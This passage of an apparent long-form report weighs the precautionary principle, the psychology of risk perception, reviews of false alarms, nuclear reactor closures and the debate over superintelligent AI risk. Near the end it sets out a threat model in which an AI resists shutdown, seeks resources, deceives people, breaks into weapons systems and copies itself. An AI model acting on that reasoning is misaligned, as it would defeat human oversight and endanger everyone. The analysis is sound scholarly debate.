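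The break-even case already treats both kinds of death as final. When it counts only people now alive, it leaves out that extinction would also prevent all later generations. The objection therefore adds something only for those who care whether there are later generations, as Jonas did. They still need to say what would end the delay, because a delay that never ends forgoes the same benefits as a refusal.

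#### Consent and the distribution of benefits

A heart patient chooses his own operation and benefits if it succeeds, but with superintelligent AI, a few companies could expose eight billion people to a danger most of them never agreed to. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe a similar conflict over fossil fuels. Fossil fuel companies gain from acting sooner and don't bear the full cost of contamination, while people who depend on the local water would do better to wait for more evidence.

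Proactionaries can reply that patients who die because someone else delayed their treatment didn't consent to that. A rule that required everyone's agreement would forbid both the launch and the delay, just as it would forbid Jonas's driver to use the road. This is a good answer to a demand for unanimity, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for everyone. More's own principle calls for a process open to everyone a decision might affect.

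The 0.75% average also covers people whose interests conflict sharply. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, while an 80-year-old's chance is about 5%. If each considers only his own survival and expects the technology to prevent his death, the 20-year-old should favour a one-year delay that cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the 80-year-old should oppose it.

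Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and more to gain. Jones similarly expects poor people to be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. One could object that a 70-year-old has already had a full life and has a weaker claim than the young. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

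The appeal to the worst off works only if the benefits reach them. If just a tenth of the people who would otherwise die could get the treatment, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths instead of 60 million, and the break-even figure would fall from 0.75% to 0.075%. People who would never get the treatment, or anything else from the technology, would still bear the risk. Anyone who cites 60 million deaths as a reason to hurry should therefore explain how the cure would reach all those people, including those who can't pay for it.

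#### Preserving humanity and improving it

Jonas would object that these calculations weigh a duty to preserve humanity against an option to improve it. But Fuller and Lipińska's approach implies that if governments exist above all to promote humanity, their duty goes beyond preserving it as it is.

A less drastic reply is that much of what critics want to speed up preserves lives. A doctor who treats a child for malaria is trying to save the child, not improve the human species, and the parents would not consider the treatment optional.

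The distinction between preserving and improving is more persuasive when the benefit is wealth for people who already live well. Jones's figures partly support it, though they don't treat preservation as an absolute duty. In the second row of his table, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction, while ordinary fast growth combined with a halved death rate justifies 29%. But that halved death rate means living to 200 on average. Jonas suspected that mortality was good for the species, so he might have considered this an alteration of human life, though many patients would see it as medicine.

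## Whether people fear new technology too much or too little

Bostrom and Jones start from an assumed probability of disaster and work out how much delay or safety spending it would justify. Voters and ministers have to estimate that probability themselves, and they often go by how dangerous a technology feels. Jonas's advice to lean towards fear is good only if that feeling is usually too weak. Psychologists have found that it is too strong for some dangers and too weak for others. The record of past warnings might show which error is more common, but people on both sides have drawn stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

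### Dangers that feel too large

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports that college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first. A group of experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first. But the experts ranked X-rays as riskier than the League members did, at seventh compared with twenty-second.

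In related studies, people scored hazards on qualities such as how voluntary the exposure is and how well scientists understand the harm. Two clusters of qualities accounted for most of the variation. Slovic called the first dread, and it covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, unfair and able to kill many people at once. The second covers hazards that seem new, invisible or slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread better predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, whereas the experts' judgments mostly followed annual deaths.

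Part of the gap between experts and the public is a disagreement about what should count as risk. The laypeople who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk also thought it killed very few people in an ordinary year, but they feared a catastrophic accident. That is a reasonable worry about any technology that has a small chance of causing a disaster, and it is also reasonable to mind a risk more when somebody else imposes it.

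Ignoring probability is harder to defend. Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the habit of concentrating on how bad an outcome would be and forgetting how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Some people read that the chance was 1% and others that it was 99%. The median answers were:

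| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, but people offered about $7. The shock was imaginary and the sums were small, so the exact figures don't matter much. Still, the pattern makes sense if people pay to get rid of their mental image of the shock, which is the same at either probability.

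The same answers also suggest that people can care too little about reducing a risk. Taken at face value, they imply that cutting the chance of a shock from 99% to 1% is worth only $3. A person who thinks like this will undervalue any measure that makes a technology much safer without making it perfectly safe.

Feelings about a technology also affect how useful people think it is. Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that people who see a high risk in a technology tend to see a low benefit in it, and those who see a low risk tend to see a high benefit. If anything, one would expect riskier technologies to be more beneficial, because people seldom keep using things that are both dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) tested the explanation that people judge both risk and benefit from a single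 overall feeling. When participants had to answer quickly, the link between high risk and low benefit became stronger. In a second experiment, participants read a short text about a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that its benefits were large tended to lower their estimates of its risk, although the text contained nothing about risk. Information about risk likewise shifted estimates of benefit.

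Weighing a technology's dangers against its benefits is difficult because people's estimates of the two are not independent. A frightened person counts the danger twice, once as a high risk and again as a low benefit. An investor who loves a new product makes the same mistake in reverse. The experiments often cited as evidence of excessive fear are therefore equally good evidence of excessive enthusiasm.

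### Dangers that hardly register

If people pay to get rid of a mental image, the number of victims should affect how much they pay as little as the probability does. William Desvousges and his colleagues found something like this in a 1993 study. They told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked how much they would pay for nets to keep the birds out. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

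People were willing to pay only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds. They seem to have imagined one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and based their payment on that image. One weakness of the study is that its materials also described the birds as a share of the whole population, and even the largest number was only about 2%. Someone who cares about the survival of the species rather than individual birds could reasonably treat all three losses as minor. Still, the same insensitivity would be very serious for a technology that might kill billions, because people who feel the same about a thousand deaths and a million will not give the larger disaster a thousand times the attention.

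People also have trouble preparing for a disaster larger than any they remember. In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), the geographer Robert Kates interviewed people who lived and worked on American flood plains and concluded that they tended to treat the worst flood they had seen as the worst they needed to worry about. Even the effect of experiencing a flood fades. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of Americans with flood insurance jumped in the year after a local flood and then fell back to its old level within about a decade, although the river was no less likely to flood.

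Sunstein attributes much of this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He notes that heat waves attract much less public attention than air travel. The Chicago heat wave of 1995 killed about 700 people, but far more people remember the crash of TWA Flight 800 the following year, which killed 230. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no examples to remember.

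Human extinction is the extreme case. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third destroys the whole future. Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk* that Parfit also predicted most people would disagree, since they would think about the individuals who die.

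Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested this prediction on 2,507 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. They agreed that extinction should be prevented, but only about a quarter of those who saw the plain version thought that going from 80% to 100% dead was worse than going from no deaths to 80%. Nearly half did when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Most did when they read that survivors would go on to build a utopia. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and give little thought to long-term consequences.

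The majority's answer is correct if only the eight billion people now alive count, because the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second only 1.6 billion more. The experiment is therefore evidence that people neglect extinction only if later generations matter. It does show that people's answers depend heavily on whether anyone has prompted them to think about those generations, which rarely happens in ordinary life. People who had considered the long-term future and decided that it was unimportant should not have changed their minds when the victims were sterilised.

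### Why people overreact and underreact

The two sets of findings are compatible if fear depends mainly on how vividly people can picture a danger. People would then overestimate the dangers they can easily picture and neglect the rest.

This seems to conflict with Slovic's result about unfamiliar hazards and Sunstein's observation that unfamiliar risks worry people more than familiar ones. But "unfamiliar" can describe either the technology or the disaster. Few people understand how a reactor works, yet almost everyone can imagine a mushroom cloud or an abandoned town. A strange technology is especially frightening when people can picture the disaster it might cause, but if the disaster is unfamiliar too, they have nothing in particular to fear.

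How much weight people give a rare risk also depends on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004) gave some participants a written description of two gambles, including the odds. Others learned about the gambles by pressing buttons and watching the results. The first group gave rare outcomes too much weight, and the second gave them too little, partly because many in the second group never saw the rare outcome. If a technology has a 1% chance of failing per use, there is a 61% chance that it will work fifty times in a row. An engineer with that record may feel the technology is safe, while a newspaper reader who has just seen a diagram of the failure finds it terrifying.

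One would therefore expect people to ignore a danger until the first disaster and overreact afterwards. Japan may have done both. In 2008, engineers at the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, nearly three times the height the plant was designed for. The company put off building stronger defences, and in 2011 a wave of roughly that height caused three reactors to melt down. Fourteen months later, Japan had stopped generating nuclear power altogether.

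### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Laboratory studies can show that people fear new technology both too much and too little, but not which mistake governments make more often. The European Environment Agency looked for an answer in past cases. For its first report on ignored warnings, published in 2001, it asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and found none strong enough to include. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency thought the Y2K computer bug might be worth examining later.

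For the second report, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", roughly a two-thirds probability, that the activity did not pose it. Their verdicts add up as follows:

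| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists still do not know | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four were the 1976 American swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 because of a crop disease that did far less damage than officials expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored, and that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

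Their numbers do not support such a broad conclusion. Hansen and Tickner searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and took most of their cases from four publications, mostly by critics of regulation. Their list is therefore a sample of complaints about precautions rather than of precautions themselves. It is good evidence that the critics were careless, since they had included asbestos in schools, the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. We can learn almost nothing from it about how many precautions are unnecessary, because nobody knows how many precautions governments took or how many needless ones the critics missed. The agency had chosen the cases in its first report because governments had ignored warnings that proved correct, so comparing the two lists does not show how common one mistake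 is relative to the other either.

The categories also make false positives hard to find. Of the 32 cases where the risk was clearly shown to be real or not, four were false positives, or one in eight. If half of the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and governments had regulated them, there would be 20 false positives out of 88 instead of four. Some undecided cases now look more likely to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner counted brain cancer from mobile phones as undecided, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause it.

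Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he objects that it treated cautious assumptions, which regulators choose to avoid underestimating a danger, as measurements. He argues that even a nonexistent risk can count as real under such criteria. Hansen and Tickner admit that sorting the cases involves judgment, and they published their reasons so that others could repeat the exercise.

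The sociologist Allan Mazur found a very different rate of false alarms when he examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher had collected the cases in 1977, before the evidence on many of them was complete. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13, or about 42%, false. His list is fairer because nobody had picked the cases for being false. But it contains only warnings that became controversies, and he counted alarms whether or not a government acted. The two reviews also disagree about the American scare of 1959 over weedkiller in cranberries, which Mazur treats as a false alarm and Hansen and Tickner consider undecided.

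Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were true more often than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference, so journalists' excitement about a warning is not a good reason to distrust it. These are only averages, and Resources points out that Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a citizen, outside any scientific institution.

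#### A false alarm can be a good decision

In January 1976, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. Only 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine before the campaign ended, and the epidemic never came. The campaign led to some deaths, and some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

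The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States about $3.9 billion, including the cost of illness and death. Spending $135 million on vaccination to prevent a repeat was worthwhile if the probability of one was above about 3.5%, or about 7% if vaccination would prevent only half the harm. Scientists at the time believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, so an estimate above 7% was not foolish. The vaccine's side effects raise the threshold, but expecting a pandemic like that of 1918 would have lowered it far more.

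The officials' actual mistake was failing to properly discuss a suggestion from one member of the advisory committee, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This was apparently because the director of the Center for Disease Control was eager to act and thought that distribution would take too long. He may have been right about distribution, but storing the vaccine had the kind of option value that makes waiting worthwhile. A committee that is afraid of one outcome can easily overlook intermediate choices.

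### What nuclear closures cost

Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false positive only if the suspected risk turned out not to exist. But people can also be too afraid of a real danger, if they respond to it with a measure that does more harm. Nuclear power is one of their 88 cases, and they say it was not a false positive because accidents happen, the waste is dangerous and reactors are expensive. All this may be true, but it leaves out the harm from the energy sources people used instead.

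Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, tried to count the deaths caused by Japan's closure of its reactors. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by around 10% in regions that had hardly used nuclear power and by up to about 40% in those that had relied on it. Utilities needed government permission to change household prices, so the differences between regions reflected their costs and not local demand. The researchers could therefore compare similar cold spells in places where prices had risen by different amounts.

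The researchers used monthly data from the 21 largest Japanese cities between 2007 and 2014. People used less electricity a month or two after prices rose, especially in winter, when most homes in Japan rely on electric heating. In places with larger price increases, very cold weather then killed more people. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of the population, so if the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

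Neidell and colleagues compared this with the deaths from the accident, citing an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. They concluded that the closure caused "more harm than good". Their 2021 article, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, is more restrained. Its abstract keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison of the two death tolls.

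The change is an improvement, because closing the reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths caused by the closure should instead be compared with those from accidents it might have prevented. On these figures, an accident like Fukushima causes about 1,360 deaths, so the closure would have had to prevent more than three of them in less than four years to save as many lives as it took. Japan had had one such accident in several decades. A much worse accident was possible, and the wind in 2011 blew most of the radioactive material out to sea. But even a disaster ten times as deadly would have needed about a one-in-three chance of happening in those years to offset the deaths from the closure. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the smoke of burning more coal, gas and oil, which would strengthen the case against the closure.

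This arithmetic makes the number of deaths look more certain than it is. World oil prices were high in 2012, so electricity would have become somewhat more expensive anyway. The researchers had data on household spending rather than electricity use, and only for households of two or more people, which leaves out old people who live alone. The evacuation deaths also complicate both sides' arguments. Many of the dead were frail people whom the authorities had moved out of hospitals and care homes, and if some of them would have been safer staying, they too died from a precaution.

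Germany closed eight of its reactors soon after the accident and the last three in 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the missing power, which let them estimate the additional deaths from coal smoke.

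Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out between drafts. Their first version put it at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from air pollution deaths. An early summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gives 1,100 such deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per life. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022) puts the published total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with pollution deaths still the largest part.

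Even the lowest estimated cost is hard to justify as a precaution against accidents. If a severe accident would cost €300 billion, spending €3 billion a year to avoid it makes sense only if its probability is above 1% a year. At €8 billion a year, the probability would have to exceed about 2.7%. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile, and suggest that psychological biases contributed to the decision. The cost would be lower, though, if the decision to close the reactors also led Germany to build wind and solar farms sooner.

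Together the two studies make a strong case that fear of a particular technology cost lives, but they do not show that people fear technology in general too much. Coal-fired power is also a technology, and Germans feared it too little. Hansen and Tickner's list, by contrast, misses a case where fear did harm without any regulation. They set aside the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because no government restricted it when a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. But frightened British parents stopped vaccinating their children, and a measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 produced more than a thousand reported cases.

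### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A more basic problem with the historical record is that when people heed a warning and no disaster follows, either the precaution worked or the warning was false. Jonas had this in mind when he wrote, in a passage quoted by Claremont Review of Books, that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming".

How much people can learn from the absence of a disaster depends on whether they heeded the warning. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true and people ignore it, the disaster follows 90% of the time. If it is true and they heed it, precautions prevent the disaster 90% of the time. When people ignore the warning and nothing happens, the chance that it was true falls from 50% to about 9%. When they heed it and nothing happens, the chance falls only to 47%. The absence of a disaster after people take precautions is therefore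 little evidence that the warning was false, and it doesn't prove that the precautions saved anyone.

One can often learn more by comparing places that took a precaution with places that did not. Around 1960, doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. In the United States, an official, Frances Kelsey, delayed the drug's approval because she wanted better evidence that it was safe, and very few American children were harmed. If every country had waited, Kelsey might have looked like a bureaucrat keeping a useful medicine from patients.

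The same comparison counts against the warning about swine flu. A fifth of Americans received the vaccine. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others, even a perfect vaccine given to a fifth of the population would only lower that to 1.2, and the disease would still spread. Other countries vaccinated almost nobody and had no epidemic either. So the vaccine probably did not prevent a disaster in 1976, and Hansen and Tickner are right to call the alarm false.

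The comparison is less clear for Y2K. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries benefited from software that others had paid to correct, and many of them relied less on computers. Better evidence comes from the repair work, where engineers set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems and some failed. The bug was therefore real, but it is unclear whether it would have caused a catastrophe or a few weeks of billing errors.

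People can also check the steps between a cause and a disaster without waiting for the disaster. After the 1974 warning about spray-can gases, scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere, and in 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The damage had begun before governments agreed to phase out the gases. When the gases later declined, ozone slowly began to recover, as the theory predicted. Researchers did the same kind of work on saccharin and found that it causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in humans. The United States then dropped the warning labels.

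Researchers can't compare countries to assess a danger that could end humanity, because every country would suffer the same outcome. They can still test each step that would lead to the disaster and look for smaller failures of the same kind. A warning becomes more credible if the people who gave it predicted that such failures would come first, and the failures then occur. If the predicted failures don't appear even where nobody has tried to prevent them, people should take the warning less seriously, because precautions can't explain their absence.

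## Whether warnings about superintelligent AI are out of proportion

Many critics think warnings about superintelligent AI get more attention than they deserve. Some say talk of extinction distracts from the harms and benefits AI is producing now. Others say warnings of extinction depend on implausible assumptions, or mainly serve the companies that build AI.

### How much attention the danger gets

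In September 2026 warnings about superintelligent AI were hard to avoid. Coxon, who was 27, wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off such a frenzy, because others had been making the same claims for years, notably Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Interest jumped after the resignation, as interest in flood insurance does after a flood, although the danger had not suddenly changed.

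Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. In the largest of their three surveys, Americans thought AI much less likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. But they gave the two kinds of harm similar ratings for how large the impact would be if they happened. This may be partly because a ten-point scale leaves little room above a high score for job losses. The similar ratings also resemble the result of the study of drowning birds, in which people would pay hardly any more to save a hundred times as many birds.

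By September 2024, academic journals had published little on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large research databases that month and found 188 different articles on the subject, of which only 81 met their criteria. The count understates how much has been written, because much of the debate takes place in books and blogs.

Lawmakers had also done little. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI directly addresses human extinction. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, though New York has since passed a law on the most advanced ones.

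The gap in spending is probably the largest. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Safety research has no comparable total because companies rarely report it separately and people disagree about what counts. But even $7 billion a year would be about 1% of the planned capital spending, while in Jones's models, spending more than 1% of GDP was justified (1% is about $300 billion a year in the United States). The ratio alone doesn't prove neglect, since cities also spend far more on buildings than on fire brigades. Whether safety is neglected depends on how much safety the next billion dollars would buy.

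Headlines therefore suggest that the danger sometimes gets too much attention, while research, law and spending suggest too little. These measures can't show whether the attention is proportionate without some estimate of how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% expects 80 million deaths among people now alive and should find 81 papers very few, but at one in a billion the expected toll is eight deaths and 81 papers are plenty.

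### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare warnings about superintelligent AI to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head. The hare decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede, which a lion stops before the animals run into the sea. Jecker and colleagues argue that headlines about extinction divert attention from serious harms AI is already causing. For example, a preliminary study found that the language model GPT-4 recommended different treatment depending on a patient's race or gender.

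Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines have this effect. Some participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, other groups saw items about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Some questions appeared in only some of the surveys.

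| Rating | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Five of the six figures for immediate harm are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines distracted people. The exception is the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall did not recur in the third survey, which is better evidence because it was larger and each participant rated all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of one.

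But the experiment tests only a mild form of distraction. Participants who read about extinction did not have to give up reading about anything else, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page leaves another story off it. The survey also reminded everyone of the present harms by asking about them. And voters can keep worrying about biased software while the officials who could address it work on other matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiment counts against distraction of individuals but leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

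In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little sign that warnings about extinction had distracted politicians from AI's present harms. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes, although he vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper also cites a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of concern can grow together. But it doesn't show how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, and it predates the much louder alarm of 2026.

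In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, says that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it "would suck all the air out of the room". He replies that nobody tells campaigners to stop discussing climate change in case it harms the discussion of child labour. The comparison is imperfect, because different officials usually handle climate change and child labour, while the same few specialists may have to write the rules for both biased software and superintelligence. His better point is that people worried about either AI problem want governments to oversee AI companies, and that quarrelling with each other makes this less likely.

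Their aims can still conflict. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argued that limits on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading but would also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. More attention would not resolve this conflict, because even lawmakers with unlimited time would still have to choose.

#### Whose harms count

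*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the UK House of Lords called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The article argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes the situation of poorer countries. Misinformation did damage in Kenya before today's language models existed, and the article predicts that AI will do more serious damage of this kind in poorer countries.

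This complaint is about whether attention is divided fairly, and evidence that British and American survey participants can worry about two things at once does not answer it. People in Nairobi would die in a global catastrophe too, so they deserve protection from it. But they also deserve some attention to the harms they face now, and they have little influence over how companies in California or ministers in London divide their time.

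#### Benefits

Jecker and colleagues also complain that people overlook AI's benefits. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines mentioned avoiding harm more often than doing good. Their examples of benefits include AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that researchers found with AI's help. They think benefits on this scale are at least as likely as an existential catastrophe.

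They are probably right about the likelihood, but the comparison also depends on the size of the harms and benefits. An antibiotic that saved a million lives a year would be one of the great achievements of medicine, and it would take 8,000 years to save as many people as are now alive. There may also be good reason for guidelines to give more space to harm, because companies already have a strong motive to pursue the benefits, as Amodei argues.

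These examples also come from specialised systems. A government could ban attempts to build superintelligence and still allow researchers to look for antibiotics with AI. Jecker and colleagues reply that it might be impossible to tell in practice which research is dangerous. If so, a ban would block more useful research than its supporters expect, but they could reduce this loss by limiting the ban to the largest general systems.

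They also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant germs, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence. They offer no estimate to support this assumption. Even if they are right, one could be consistent by doing more about the other dangers instead of less about AI.

### Are the assumptions too weak?

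Bareis and colleagues doubt that the danger is clearly real, which makes the distraction matter more. They found that many of the 81 papers define AI in terms of competition with humans, and that a considerable number bring in consciousness or sentience without explaining how a computer would acquire it. Hardly any discuss the chips, electricity, investment and political conditions that an advanced AI would need.

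Bareis and colleagues also distrust the numbers, which they say carry an "aura of perceived objectivity". One paper suggests that a certain design could reduce the risk to about 0.05%, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The criticism is fair when a paper presents a guess as a precise figure, but the solution is to present the guess honestly, with a range, because people who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide how much to spend on it.

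The usual argument for the danger does not depend on consciousness. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in roughly these steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may pursue a goal that differs from what its makers intended.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system has reason to seek the first and avoid the second.
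3. AI systems that can improve AI may become far more capable than people in a short time.
4. When people notice the mistake and try to correct it, the system may resist, and by then it may be able to win.

The first step is like the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A chess program takes its opponent's queen because this helps it win, and nobody thinks it needs feelings to do so.

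Each step can fail. Engineers might learn to specify goals well enough, and a system might do a limited task without seeking anything else. The neglected chips and power stations matter most to the third step. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in the sample, argues that physical limits and scarce resources will eventually slow AI's growth. But a limit protects people only if AI reaches it before becoming dangerous, and nobody has shown where the limit is.

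Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" more than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence does not establish this. They reviewed only peer-reviewed articles, although they say that other kinds of publication dominate the debate, and a bad paper about a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent. If the existing research ignores economics and politics, governments should pay economists and political scientists to study the question, which would give it more attention.

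#### Would there be time to step in?

Richards and colleagues accept that superintelligence might be possible but argue that people could stop it at many points. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a sensible system would try to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Building such an economy would take a long time and give people many chances to reconsider. People could also refuse to let AI control weapons of mass destruction.

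Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could trick people into giving it what it needs, break into computers that control weapons, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the best chance to step in is before anyone builds one. But developers may not recognise a dangerous system in time, and competition gives them a reason to play down the signs. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading companies joined.

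Both sides assume too much. Swoboda and colleagues treat superior intelligence almost as a guarantee of success, but a highly intelligent system without robots would still need people to replace its failed chips. Richards and colleagues reason as if people would take any chance to intervene. If people have five independent chances and a 50% probability of taking each one, they miss all five only about 3% of the time. But the same cause could make them miss all five. Suppose there is a 20% probability of a fierce race between countries, in which people take each chance only 10% of the time, and that otherwise they take each one 60% of the time. The average is still 50%, but they now miss all five about 13% of the time.

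Having many opportunities to step in is therefore a good reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, though by less than one might expect from their number. It is also a reason to pay attention, since people are unlikely to use opportunities they have not prepared for.

Other critics argue that every serious danger from AI depends on human recklessness, malice or incompetence, so governments should address those rather than superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every careless decision counts as human weakness, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Finding out which kinds of carelessness could lead to extinction requires studying how extinction might happen.

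### Do companies profit from the alarm?

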